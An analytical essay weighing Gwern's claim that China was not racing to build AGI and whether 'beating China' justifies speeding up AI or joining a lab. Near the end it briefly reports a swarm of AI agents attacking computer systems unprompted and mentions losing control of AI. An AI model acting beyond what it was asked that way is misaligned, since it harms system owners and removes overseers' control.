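# Gwern's argument that China was not racing on AI, and "beating China" as a reason to build faster

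## What was the "beat China" argument for building AI faster?

The "beat China" argument is that the United States should build advanced AI quickly because otherwise China will build it first. In 2023 and 2024, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that Chinese labs trailed the leading American ones and were not trying to overtake them, and that beating China was therefore a weak reason to speed up AI development or to take a job at a leading lab.

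Gwern is a pseudonymous essayist known in AI largely for one early prediction. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model (a program that learns to predict text) more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor. Few researchers took much notice, but Gwern responded with *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on the idea that simple neural networks will keep getting more capable as people train larger ones on more data with more compute (the computing power that specialised chips supply). In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, a conversation from August 2024, Gwern recalled that the idea had once seemed like "magical thinking". The 2020 essay also briefly discusses Chinese AI companies, which Gwern called "a question mark" and suspected people of overestimating. Gwern was judging them as an outsider and acknowledged the language barrier.

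### The argument in two versions

The argument, called the race justification here, is that one should build advanced AI faster, or help a lab do so, because China would otherwise build it first. The AI in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Advocates seldom spell out the argument's steps, and they use it to defend two quite different decisions. The policy version is about what governments should do.

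1. Whoever reaches AGI first will gain a lasting economic and military advantage.
2. China is trying to reach AGI first, and is close enough to manage it if America slows down.
3. Regulation or a pause would slow American labs and leave Chinese ones unaffected.
4. A Chinese victory would be worse than the added danger that comes with American haste.
5. So the United States should not pause AI development or regulate it heavily.

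The career version of the argument is meant for someone who worries about the dangers of AI and is wondering whether to work for a company that builds it.

1. China is trying to reach AGI first and could succeed, with bad results for everyone else.
2. The West stays ahead only if its leading labs can hire enough talented people.
3. One more capable employee lengthens the lead, and a safety-minded one also makes the lab more careful.
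4. So a safety-minded person should join a leading lab, even to help make its models more powerful.

Both versions depend on the same factual claim about China, which Gwern disputed. The career version also assumes that a single employee makes a noticeable difference to the lead or to the lab's conduct, which no fact about China could establish.

### Who made the argument

People in the technology industry made the policy version of the argument publicly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking labs to pause AI research for at least six months, and more than a thousand researchers and executives signed it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, objected that a pause would "simply benefit China", as Prakash reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (2023). He did want people to meet as soon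 as possible to discuss "appropriate guardrails", according to the South China Morning Post. A Microsoft executive quoted at the start of Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* stated the premise about regulation more bluntly, saying that Chinese institutions would not slow down simply because Americans had decided to. In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen ended an essay defending AI with a call for Western dominance and the line "We win, they lose", which Fortune (2023) quoted.

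The "beat China" argument is older than chatbots, and at first it had nothing to do with AGI. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, testified to the US Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on up to 87 million users. According to the transcript in CNN's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018), he proposed special consent for face recognition, then added that American companies must still be free to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Photographers also captured his prepared notes, which included a reply to proposals to split up the company, quoted in Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points*: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

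Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers and sells to the Pentagon, made the "beat China" argument more persistently than most. The House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2023), the record of a hearing that July, includes "The AI War and How to Win It", an essay by Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, alongside Andreessen's. In April 2025, Wang (2025) was still recommending steps "to stay ahead of China" to another House committee. *July 2023 News* (2023), an issue of Gwern's newsletter, puts Scale's lobbying on the Chinese AI threat at more than $1 million a year. That roughly fits the $5.2 million reported for 2020 to mid-2025 by Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying disclosures, though that total covers Scale's lobbying on all subjects.

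Among the heads of AI labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI seems to have made this argument early. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from 2026, repeats a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Andreessen's firm paid for a website against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site included a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

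Anthropic is harder to judge, and it matters most for the career version of the argument because former OpenAI researchers founded it out of alarm at the pace of progress. A commenter on an internet forum wrote of having heard from many people that "needing to beat China" was one of the main justifications for Anthropic's capabilities research, the work of making models more powerful. This is weak evidence, because it is a second-hand account from unnamed people and the commenter gave it only an 80% chance of being true. Transformer recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first, and that in a 2024 essay he described an "entente strategy" in which allied countries would scale up AI quickly while denying rivals the key chips. These statements clearly support racing as a coalition, but they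 do not show whether Anthropic recruited people with the argument or started its capabilities research because of it.

Many of these people stood to gain from being believed. Scale wanted defence contracts, Altman wanted funding and Zuckerberg wanted to avoid a break-up of his company. Those interests are a good reason to check what they said about China, but they don't make them wrong. Plenty of people without contracts to win shared the worry.

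The meaning of "beating China" also changed. Under President Biden, officials who feared that China might reach AGI first focused on keeping advanced chips from China. Several of President Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. For David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", a goal that selling American chips to China might even serve. Gwern's argument applies mainly to the older version, in which winning means reaching AGI first.

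### Chinese AI in spring 2023

American fears of losing a race date largely from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a New Generation AI Development Plan with the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Leading in AI can mean many things besides building AGI. The consultancy McKinsey expected AI to add about $600 billion a year to the Chinese economy by 2030, mostly through driverless cars, factory robots and healthcare, as Weerasekara and Ricci reported in *Chip war and censorship hobble Chinese tech giants in chatbot race* (2023).

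Their article followed an awkward week for Baidu, the Chinese search company. Baidu had unveiled Ernie Bot, its answer to OpenAI's ChatGPT, with a pre-recorded demonstration in which the bot summarised the plot of a science-fiction novel and solved a simple equation. Baidu's shares fell by as much as 10% during the event but recovered the next day, when brokers who had tried the bot reviewed it favourably. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, guessed that OpenAI had spent as long testing GPT-4, its newest model, as Baidu had spent building Ernie Bot. The pre-recorded demonstration was ambiguous evidence of the bot's quality, though, because Baidu also had to worry about what it might say on politics, and a cautious company might have pre-recorded a demonstration of a good model too.

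Chinese regulators tightened the political constraint in April, when they published draft rules to keep chatbots to the Communist Party's line. The columnist Ezra Klein called the draft "much more restrictive than anything the United States or Europe is imagining" and saw it as a reason to doubt there was a race. Nonzero fairly replied that Beijing may have wanted to keep AI research under central control without wanting less of it, and that government labs could carry on regardless. But the same piece also argued that central control tends to slow research.

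Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, give a broader and somewhat more flattering picture. They examined 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022 and judged the best of them "not far behind" Western ones, based on benchmark scores and size. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, for instance, set a record on SuperGLUE, a test of English comprehension. Huawei's PanGu-α had 207 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, against 175 billion for GPT-3. But the paper's own figures give reason to doubt the comparison by size, because Huawei stopped training early, after using about a fifth of GPT-3's compute, and Alibaba stopped training its PLUG model after 35 of a planned 120 days. The sample also ends before GPT-4, so "not far behind" refers to Western models that were no longer the most capable when the study came out.

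One of their findings is evidence against Gwern's argument. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a lab sponsored by the science ministry and the city government, seemed to them to be China's most ambitious project aimed explicitly at AGI.

### Chips and export controls

Training a frontier model takes many chips working together. Baidu's researchers estimated that one of their larger models, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, needed 28 days on 2,048 V100 chips from the American company Nvidia. A single V100 would have needed about 157 years, and it has too little memory to hold the model. Even GPT-3, which is smaller, takes up at least 500 gigabytes, while a V100 has at most 32. Developers therefore split both the model and the work across chips. In each training step, the chips compute their shares, exchange results and slightly change the parameters before the next step can begin. If the links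 between them are slow, the chips sit idle much of the time. This is why developers put thousands of chips in one site and join them with very fast connections, and why in 2023 the same number of chips scattered among a hundred universities and firms was far less useful for training a frontier model.

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and chip design software to China. These export controls covered Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, then the standard chips for large training runs. The threshold depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with others, and Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 with slower connections for Chinese buyers. China had few substitutes at the time. Ding and Xiao studied 26 models, and developers explicitly reported training only three of them without Nvidia chips.

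The controls were not to blame, though, for the state of Chinese AI in spring 2023. Companies had stockpiled chips before the rule took effect, and in November 2022 a Baidu executive told investors that the impact would be "quite limited in the near future". The curtailed runs at Huawei and Alibaba date from the first half of 2021, well over a year before the rule, so something else must have held them back, whether money, supply or willingness to spend.

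### Being behind, racing and following

China could have good AI without racing, and it could be a threat even if it is behind.

China's lag in AI is the time between a capability first appearing in an American model and a Chinese model matching it, and it is hard to measure. The Chinese server maker Inspur trained Yuan 1.0 with slightly more compute than GPT-3 and released it in October 2021, 17 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Those 17 months measure the lag in compute, but the lag in what the models could do might have been longer or shorter.

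A country or company is racing if it commits large resources to reaching AGI before a rival, and even a strong lab may not be doing that. Gwern's example in 2020 was Google, which had the chips, budget and staff to outdo GPT-3 but, in Gwern's view, lacked the conviction that scaling would work. Within two years Google had trained PaLM, which was three times the size of GPT-3. A rival that isn't racing today can start, and that would probably take less time than building up talent and hardware from nothing.

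A fast follower lets others make the expensive first advance, then copies it and deploys it cheaply. It saves money by skipping the failed experiments and by knowing that success is possible. Gwern's essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who said the only secret worth keeping about the atomic bomb was that it could be built, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to solving it. A good follower can stay close behind without racing, so an impressive Chinese model, such as the one DeepSeek released in January 2025, does not by itself show that China is trying to reach AGI first. Fast following also weakens the premise that the Microsoft executive took for granted, because if Chinese labs depend on American ones to find out what works, an American slowdown leaves them with less to copy.

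## Why did Gwern think China was behind and not racing?

Gwern made two claims about China that need different evidence. One was that Chinese labs were behind and would stay behind, which Gwern was already saying in early 2023. The other was that nobody in China was racing, which Gwern stated most clearly in 2024.

Gwern made an early version of the argument in tweets on 30 and 31 January 2023, prompted by news of Baidu's coming chatbot, and archived them two weeks later (Gwern 2023). Gwern expected the bot "to suck", because none of Baidu's language models had come near GPT-3 and Baidu lacked the three years of human preference ratings that OpenAI had used to tune its own. Gwern also thought China was behind in hardware and "rapidly falling further behind" since the export controls. Chinese organisations kept their data in separate stores, much of it about online shopping or national security,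 and Gwern thought this less useful for AGI than open Western collections of web text and images. In February, Gwern (2023) asked why people in China were so excited about ChatGPT, which didn't accept Chinese sign-ups, if Chinese firms had models as good.

Gwern made this argument most fully in November 2024, after the economist Scott Sumner asked why advanced chips were selling so cheaply in Chinese wholesale markets. In *The State of Chinese AI*, Gwern replied with an "extreme bear case", a deliberately pessimistic story to set against the usual one that China was six months behind and about to leap ahead. Gwern did not "necessarily believe all this too strongly", knew no Mandarin and had relied on English-language news, so the details are closer to a hypothesis than to findings. Gwern was firmer in concluding that it was "far from obvious" that a real arms race with China existed.

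### Chips

Gwern guessed that mainland China had hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips in late 2024, but in small lots, "a dozen here, a thousand there". Training a frontier model required having the chips in one place and a single owner willing to commit them to one training run for three months or more. Smugglers could bring in chips by the suitcase, but nobody could build a frontier data centre that way. In the United States, by contrast, Elon Musk could gather 100,000 chips within about a year.

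Eva Behrens had made a similar argument in her 2023 essay "The AGI Race Between the US and China Doesn't Exist", which Gwern listed in *July 2023 News*. Behrens thought China could neither buy the necessary chips nor learn to make them soon. Its government had been trying since the 1990s, and two early state projects had left it with one company making chips of mid-2000s quality.

One critic replied that China had built 162 of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, compensating for weaker chips with quantity. A defender answered that most of them probably predated the export controls, and the critic responded that one of the two Chinese machines in the top ten ran on Chinese-designed chips. But the ranking measures how fast a machine solves a large system of equations at high precision, which is a poor guide to how well it would train a language model. A better objection was that the controls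 would take years to have their full effect, so they matter little to anyone who thinks AGI is imminent. Behrens had partly conceded this in a footnote, writing that Nvidia's H800, another slowed-down chip for Chinese buyers, was still good enough for models about the size of GPT-3 and would only start to hold developers back as models grew.

In September 2023, Patel, Ahmad and Xie wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the controls were clearly failing, and pointed to progress at Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. By 2024 Gwern accepted that there was plenty of evasion, and thought that even lifting the controls "would not change the big picture".

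If Chinese companies would not build frontier data centres even with free access to chips, then the controls can't be the main reason the chips were scattered. The reason must be that nobody with enough money wanted to gather them in one place. A government that wanted to could order the owners to pool their chips, or build a large site and fill it over a year or two. The scattered chips are good evidence that China was behind in 2024, but they don't show that it would stay behind.

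### Copying, and the challenge to name three results

Gwern also thought that Chinese labs were mostly fast followers. Copying required "no leaps of faith", so they had tried to match GPT-4's coding skills, then OpenAI's video generator Sora, then the latest version of the image generator Midjourney. Gwern expected copying to get harder. One or two keen research groups could match a model trained on 128 chips, but matching one trained on a million would take determination that Gwern did not see at Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent.

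In the tweet of January 2023, Gwern listed ten Western AI results from the past year, including ChatGPT, the image generator Stable Diffusion and the speech recogniser Whisper, and challenged readers to name "even 3 Chinese AI results as important". In spring 2024 Gwern was still repeating the challenge about twice a year. The Chinese results only had to be plausibly as good, and people could nominate older ones whose importance had since become clear. Gwern counted about one legitimate answer in all that time.

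Gwern asked for particular achievements, which is a useful corrective to the counts of papers, patents and engineering graduates that people often cite as proof of Chinese strength. But the test has several faults. Gwern set the question, judged the answers and could not read Chinese papers. The audience was also small, with about 6,500 views on the January tweet when Gwern archived it, and it was English-speaking. If an important result had circulated only in Chinese, few of those readers would have known about it.

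Gwern's standard for what mattered excluded some answers in advance. Gwern expected Chinese AI to lead in face recognition but questioned whether that was important, and set aside GLM, a language model from Tsinghua University, because "everyone says" it was bad. Microsoft's Beijing lab was "always an awkward example" because its researchers devised residual networks in 2015, a design that almost every large model now uses, but worked for an American company. The Western list drew on several countries, and much of it came from DeepMind in London. Most rich countries would fail the test on their own, which Gwern partly acknowledged in 2024 by asking what had happened to Japanese, South Korean and EU research.

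A larger problem is that the challenge only measures who reaches a result first. A lab that matched every American result two months later would score zero, as would one that took five years. The lack of good answers supports Gwern's claim that Chinese labs were following, but it doesn't show how far behind they were or whether anyone in China was trying to overtake.

In 2024, Gwern argued on the forum LessWrong about how far behind China was with Andrew Burns, a user who wanted the West to get AGI first. Burns pointed to a model from the Chinese company SenseTime that reportedly beat GPT-4 Turbo on some measures, and to Vidu, a video generator that he called a Sora clone. Gwern answered that Vidu's samples were clearly worse than Sora's and relied on an easy kind of shot, in which the camera moves across a still scene. Gwern had been hearing for almost a decade that Chinese AI was about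 to crush the West. Some people in China were also pessimistic about the country's progress. EAI (2024), from the East Asian Institute in Singapore, noted that days after OpenAI unveiled Sora, a trending topic on the social network Weibo was whether Sora had widened the gap between Chinese and American AI yet again.

Then in June the Chinese company Kuaishou released Kling, which made convincing videos of people eating and drinking, while OpenAI had still not released Sora to the public. Burns said "there is no moat", meaning that nothing protected the Western lead, because Chinese firms could copy, steal or brute-force any advance. He gave a 60% chance that a Chinese model would top a popular chatbot ranking by the end of the year. He argued that advising people to disregard China made sense only if it stayed a few steps behind, and that labs that get similar performance "aren't behind".

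In the replies, one commenter guessed that Alibaba's strong new model, Qwen 2, was really Meta's Llama 3 with small changes and some training on the test questions, but offered no evidence. Another asked how Burns had got from video generators having no moat to his much larger claims about China, and Burns admitted that his thinking was "a bit scattered".

Burns was right that the lag in video was short, about four months from OpenAI's first Sora clips to Kling, and Gwern's comments on Vidu now look too dismissive. But Burns and Gwern both described the Chinese method as fast copying. To reach AGI first, a Chinese lab would at some point have to do something that no American lab had yet shown to be possible, and Kling was not an example of that.

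### Money and political risk

Gwern replied to Sumner that the chips were cheap mainly because few people in China wanted them. Competition among open models had pushed profits towards zero, customers were reluctant to pay for AI subscriptions, and it would have been hard to find uses that changed the economy even for free models. The price could also have fallen because smugglers had brought in so many chips. Gwern allowed for some of this but gave no figures to show how much each explanation contributed, so the low price is weak evidence for either.

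Some investors were willing to fund Chinese AI start-ups. In June 2023 Reuters reported that MiniMax, a Chinese start-up working on ChatGPT-like systems, was close to raising more than $250 million at a valuation of about $1.2 billion. That is a lot for a young company, but little compared with the $10 billion that Microsoft had reportedly committed to OpenAI a few months earlier. The sum is consistent with Chinese companies wanting good chatbots, but much too small for an attempt to outspend the American leaders.

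Political control also held back demand. In *China notes, July '23*, Dan Wang (2023) observed that Americans were working ChatGPT into their lives while most Chinese people could not use anything like it, and that Beijing was keeping AI largely for censorship, face recognition and other forms of control. Wang's suggested minimum test was whether Chinese consumers would have homegrown alternatives by the end of the year. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public at the end of August, so this obstacle turned out to be temporary.

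Gwern thought Chinese founders had their own reasons to be timid. If a start-up failed, its investors could go after the founder's life savings or apartment. Success was also risky, and Gwern's example was Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who vanished from public view in 2020. Behrens had used the same example, and a critic replied that Ma got into trouble at least partly for a speech attacking the regulators, since the heads of other companies as large as Alibaba had deferred to Beijing and been fine. If the critic is right, the danger lay in defying the Party, and founders could safely be ambitious in AI as long as the Party approved. Founders who depend so heavily on the Party's approval might be slow to start a race on their own, but they would probably join one quickly if Party leaders asked.

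### Was the Chinese state trying to reach AGI?

Behrens thought that the Party actively disliked the idea. Nobody knew how to stop a large language model from mentioning a forbidden subject, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, so any sufficiently powerful Chinese model would eventually embarrass its maker, and the authorities would shut it down. On this account, the Party wanted narrow, controllable AI for surveillance and censorship.

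Critics accused Behrens of trusting what China said it wanted over what its actions showed, since China did a lot of research on language models despite supposedly having no interest in scaling them. One critic predicted that "China is not racing for AGI" would age as badly as the assurance that Russia had no plans to invade Ukraine. The criticism is a fair reply to the claim that China had no interest in language models, and Behrens seems to have underrated how much political risk companies and officials would tolerate for a useful product. It is a weaker reply to the claim that China wasn't racing, because a company can want a good language model without believing in AGI. The same critic agreed that America would easily win if both countries raced, but thought that China would carry on if America stopped.

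Gwern had already misjudged the Chinese government once on a related question. In November 2022, seven weeks after the export controls took effect, Gwern was surprised to see no sign of a rescue for the Chinese chip industry and speculated that Xi Jinping did not think advanced chips mattered much. A few weeks later, Reuters reported that China was preparing a $143 billion package, and Gwern added a correction. This mistake is a good reason to be careful about inferring the Chinese government's intentions from a lack of announcements, though the money was for chips in general and does not show that Xi wanted AGI.

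Two years later, Gwern drew on a trip report by Steve Hsu, a physicist and podcaster who had just returned from China. Hsu had long talked up Chinese science, which made his admission of weakness more credible. In a thread reposted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024), Gwern highlighted Hsu's description of Chinese scientific culture as "mafia"-like and took the report as evidence that China was content to be a fast follower. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern wrote that only one side was racing, then asked what the winner would do next.

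The transcript of Hsu's podcast gives a different impression. Hsu said that the scientists, investors and business people he met had a "quiet confidence" that nothing the United States did could stop China's rise. They expected China to do the AI training it needed and not to fall far behind in the race for AGI. According to Hsu, China had national plans to build data centres, make the chips for them and supply the power. His contacts accepted that China might not fully catch up and might wait years for the most advanced chipmaking machines, but this did not worry them. After Gwern's thread spread, Hsu added a correction, saying that government and industry in China did plan together to stay at the frontier of AI.

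Gwern was right about the mood, since the people Hsu spoke to were relaxed about never fully catching up and did not sound as if they were racing. But he was wrong, or at least too quick, about the planning, because China had national plans for chips, data centres and power. Hsu's evidence is also thin, because he could not name his sources or say much about what he had learned, and they had some reason to sound confident in front of an American visitor.

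Stronger evidence for Gwern's view came from people who wanted a race. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published a report recommending a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of its commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the report contained nothing to support this claim. The journalist Garrison Lovely went through its 793 pages and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

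Lovely later defended the finding in the comments on *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI*, a 2025 post attacking forecasts like Gwern's. He stressed that he had never asserted that China was "definitively NOT" rushing to build AGI. He was asking why, if the commission had good evidence, its report didn't include it. The evidence might have been classified. But the commissioners had staff, time and every incentive to publish whatever they could, so the lack of evidence in their report means more than a lack of replies on Twitter.

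When a critic asked Lovely what would change his mind, he suggested a dramatic step, such as a government moving much of its country's compute into projects that it owned or had under contract. The critic thought this too strict, since Chinese labs could catch up without it. Lovely's standard at least treats both countries alike. He noted that the US government was not racing by that standard either, although some American companies were. Whether Chinese companies were racing is harder to settle from the commission's report or Hsu's travels, but the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which openly aimed to build AGI, is evidence against the claim that nobody in China was trying.

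## If China was behind, was beating it still a reason to speed up or join a lab?

Gwern believed that Chinese labs were behind and that hardly anyone in China was trying to overtake. Gwern also gave two arguments against Americans speeding up just to be safe. Racing a rival who isn't racing may persuade the rival to start, and reaching AGI a year or two early is worth little to a country with no plan for using the time.

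### Racing someone who isn't racing

In Gwern's scenario, the American effort to beat China to AGI prompts China to start racing. The United States builds AGI and demonstrates it. Xi Jinping realizes how badly he has misjudged AI, declares a national emergency and sets out to build a Chinese AGI within a year. As fast followers, his engineers have an easier job, and they can steal or imitate much of the American work.

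A very large American lead might also frighten Chinese leaders into doing something worse than racing. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if they believed American companies were nearing AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late.

One reply is that China will carry on whatever America does. Alvin Wang Graylin called this "complete BS" on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. But when the heads of several American labs called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer thought this response probably reflected the rivalry at the time and might change once Chinese companies saw dangerous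 behaviour in their own models.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed slowing down AI development and also keeping advanced chips from China. China's commerce ministry called this proof of a pursuit of "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). One commentator in the state-run Global Times objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. These complaints fit Gwern's argument that trying to win provokes the other side, but they are weak evidence for it, because a government that had always meant to race would probably have complained in the same words.

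Even if China would carry on, that is a reason for America not to stop, but Gwern was arguing against speeding up. A country that is ahead can keep working at its present pace, or slightly slower, without losing its lead. A permanent halt, however, would need an agreement. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign one that leaves it in second place for good, and that the United States would have to threaten to slow China's progress to get a mutual deal.

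### "Then what?"

Gwern asked people who favoured a race what they would do in the year or so before China caught up, and listed some possibilities.

The United States could use its AGI to hack and sabotage Chinese AI projects by every means short of nuclear war. The sabotage would have to go on indefinitely, since each success would only delay China, and China could attack American data centres in return. The United States could ask the UN to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, but China has nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council. It could share or license the technology to placate Beijing. That is more plausible, but it would give up the lead that America had raced to gain, and America could offer such a deal before taking the risks of a race. Or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10%. That growth is a reason to want AGI,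 but it gives America little reason to get it before China.

Gwern also asked who "you" refers to in these plans. An engineer or chief executive who helps win the race will not decide what happens next. Presidents, generals and voters will have a say, and they tend to choose whatever is easiest at the time.

Some people would leave the problem to the AGIs, which might be clever enough to solve it. Gwern called this "unserious", because it fails if the winner has already refused every plan that would work. That seems to dismiss the idea a little too quickly, since a much more capable adviser might find something that isn't on the list, such as better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, which would make a Chinese AGI less frightening. But nobody can promise this, and it is a weak reason to accept extra danger now.

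A better objection is that the lead might grow. An AGI that can do AI research can help build a better AGI, so a one-year head start could become an enormous gap in ability. A commenter on Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* doubted that even this would decide the race. The commenter argued that a lab a million times ahead in capability may be only a few months ahead in time, and that a rival that starts improving itself later but faster would overtake it. The leader could prevent that by buying up all the chips or otherwise obstructing everyone else, which the commenter thought would take dirty tactics. So a self-improving AGI might make sabotage more effective, but the leader would still have to be willing to use it.

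If followers can overtake the leader, being first matters less than advocates of racing suppose, and a leader who slows down cannot count on staying ahead.

### The Manhattan Project

Gwern compared this to the American project to build the atomic bomb, which began out of fear that Hitler would get one first. The work continued even after it became clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious project. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the United States did.

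The comparison fits the "then what?" question well. American leaders had four years without a nuclear rival and tried mild versions of two of Gwern's options. They proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviets rejected, and otherwise mostly carried on as before. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. Gwern argues that an attack would, at least in theory, have kept the monopoly but was never going to happen, and that America would have been better off never putting itself in that position.

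The comparison with the atomic bomb works less well as an argument about who starts a race. The Soviet project began during the war, before anyone had demonstrated a bomb, and was prompted partly by intelligence about British and American work. That supports the idea that one country's effort sets off another's, but it also suggests that the follower may start early and in secret, when outsiders see no race. In 1942 the fear of a German bomb was reasonable. The scientists' mistake, if they made one, was failing to reconsider when the facts changed, and someone who relies on Gwern's view of China could likewise fail to reconsider if China starts racing.

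AI also has a commercial use that the atomic bomb lacked. Companies would build powerful models for profit even if China had no AI industry, so no longer using the race as a justification would not end the work the way it might have at Los Alamos.

*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) uses a later precedent from the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, though it was behind. This precedent is closer to Gwern's factual claim, since the error was overestimating a real rival.

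### When would speeding up pay?

Some invented numbers show why it matters how far behind China is. Suppose that speeding up adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI that then kills most people, and cuts the chance of China reaching AGI first by 1 percentage point. The cut is twice as large as the added risk, so speeding up reduces expected harm only if China arriving first would be more than half as bad as the catastrophe.

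If speeding up cuts the chance by 10 points instead, *h* only has to be above 0.5/10, or one twentieth. Many people who worry about AI would accept that.

The size of the cut depends heavily on the lag. If China is years behind and isn't trying to overtake, it is unlikely to arrive first whatever America does, so speeding up can barely lower that chance. With a cut of 0.1 points, China arriving first would have to be five times as bad as the catastrophe to justify speeding up. If the two countries are a few months apart, speeding up might well decide which arrives first. Speeding up could also provoke China. If it cuts the chance by 3 points directly but adds 2 points back by frightening China into a crash programme, the net cut is 1 point and the threshold is again one half. A frightened China would probably also take more risks, which would add to the 0.5.

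Advocates of racing can reply that *h* is large. Anthropic's paper on AI leadership in 2028 describes a world in which authoritarian regimes shape the rules for AI and the best models "enable automated repression at scale". Amodei has added that Chinese projects would run the same risks of losing control that American companies try to prevent, and that if they avoided those, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. A dictatorship that could never be overthrown might easily be more than a twentieth as bad as a catastrophe, and some people would say more than half as bad. This reply is strong if the race is close, but if China has almost no chance of winning, even a very bad outcome adds little to the case for speeding up.

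Bauschard makes a useful objection to Amodei's version. A country that leads in chatbots, cyberattacks, robots or factories may not lead in the others. To turn a better model into military domination, China would also need minerals, factories, trained soldiers and a lead that lasted past the next American release. A Chinese model that topped a leaderboard for a month would have a very small *h*.

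### How much do safety rules cost?

When people cite the race as a reason not to regulate AI, the question is how much a rule would shrink America's lead. The essayist Scott Alexander tried to estimate this in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in November 2025. He accepted for the sake of argument that there was a race.

Alexander started from an estimate that America had ten times as much compute as China, which he took to mean a lead of one to two years. He then estimated the cost of the safety bills under discussion, which mostly required large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already ran such tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million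 for a lab to do the same, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at the labs told him that delay and complexity would bring the cost nearer to 1%. He added another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits, and concluded that America's advantage would fall from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

By Alexander's conversion of compute into time, that would shorten America's lead by roughly three to six days. Selling chips to China would shorten it far more. He cited projections that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if the government allowed sales of advanced chips. He noted that some of the people who warned most loudly that safety rules would help China, including David Sacks, also supported selling it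 chips. He thought safety rules might even lengthen the lead, because they push labs to protect their models from theft.

Rohit Krishnan, of Strange Loop Canon, agreed with most of these points but not the conclusion. His main objection was that a rule burdens a company beyond the salaries of the people who carry it out. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, are legal staff, and he thought they slow the company by far more than that. Krishnan also doubted the claim that Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, does, and the Party has often moved money quickly towards whatever it decides is important.

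Krishnan is right that Alexander estimated the cost of the tests much more carefully than the effect of the friction. But Krishnan didn't measure that effect either, and he conceded that Facebook's lawyers presumably prevent enough trouble to be worth having. If safety rules made American labs 10% slower, which is a generous assumption for Krishnan's argument, the labs would lose a little over a month of their lead each year. A two-year lead would last a long time at that rate, but a three-month lead would be gone in two and a half years. Alexander calculated his estimate of a one-to-two-year lead from compute, and by autumn 2026 some analysts thought the actual research lead was only a few months.

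Krishnan also asked what losing would mean. If AI turns out to be a useful but ordinary technology, the loser ends up like Europe, which he thought was "not that bad". If it becomes something like a god, "losing is forever". The second case gives the strongest reason to hurry, but it is also the one in which mistakes in building the AI would do the most harm.

### Spending the lead on safety

Gwern's list leaves out one use for a lead, slowing down and making the technology safer before anyone else catches up. Amodei came to favour this in 2026, though he still firmly supported staying ahead of China.

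Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, and studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, AI was speeding up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei thought that an extra year or two of work on such models could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of development, and that governments then seek agreement with China.

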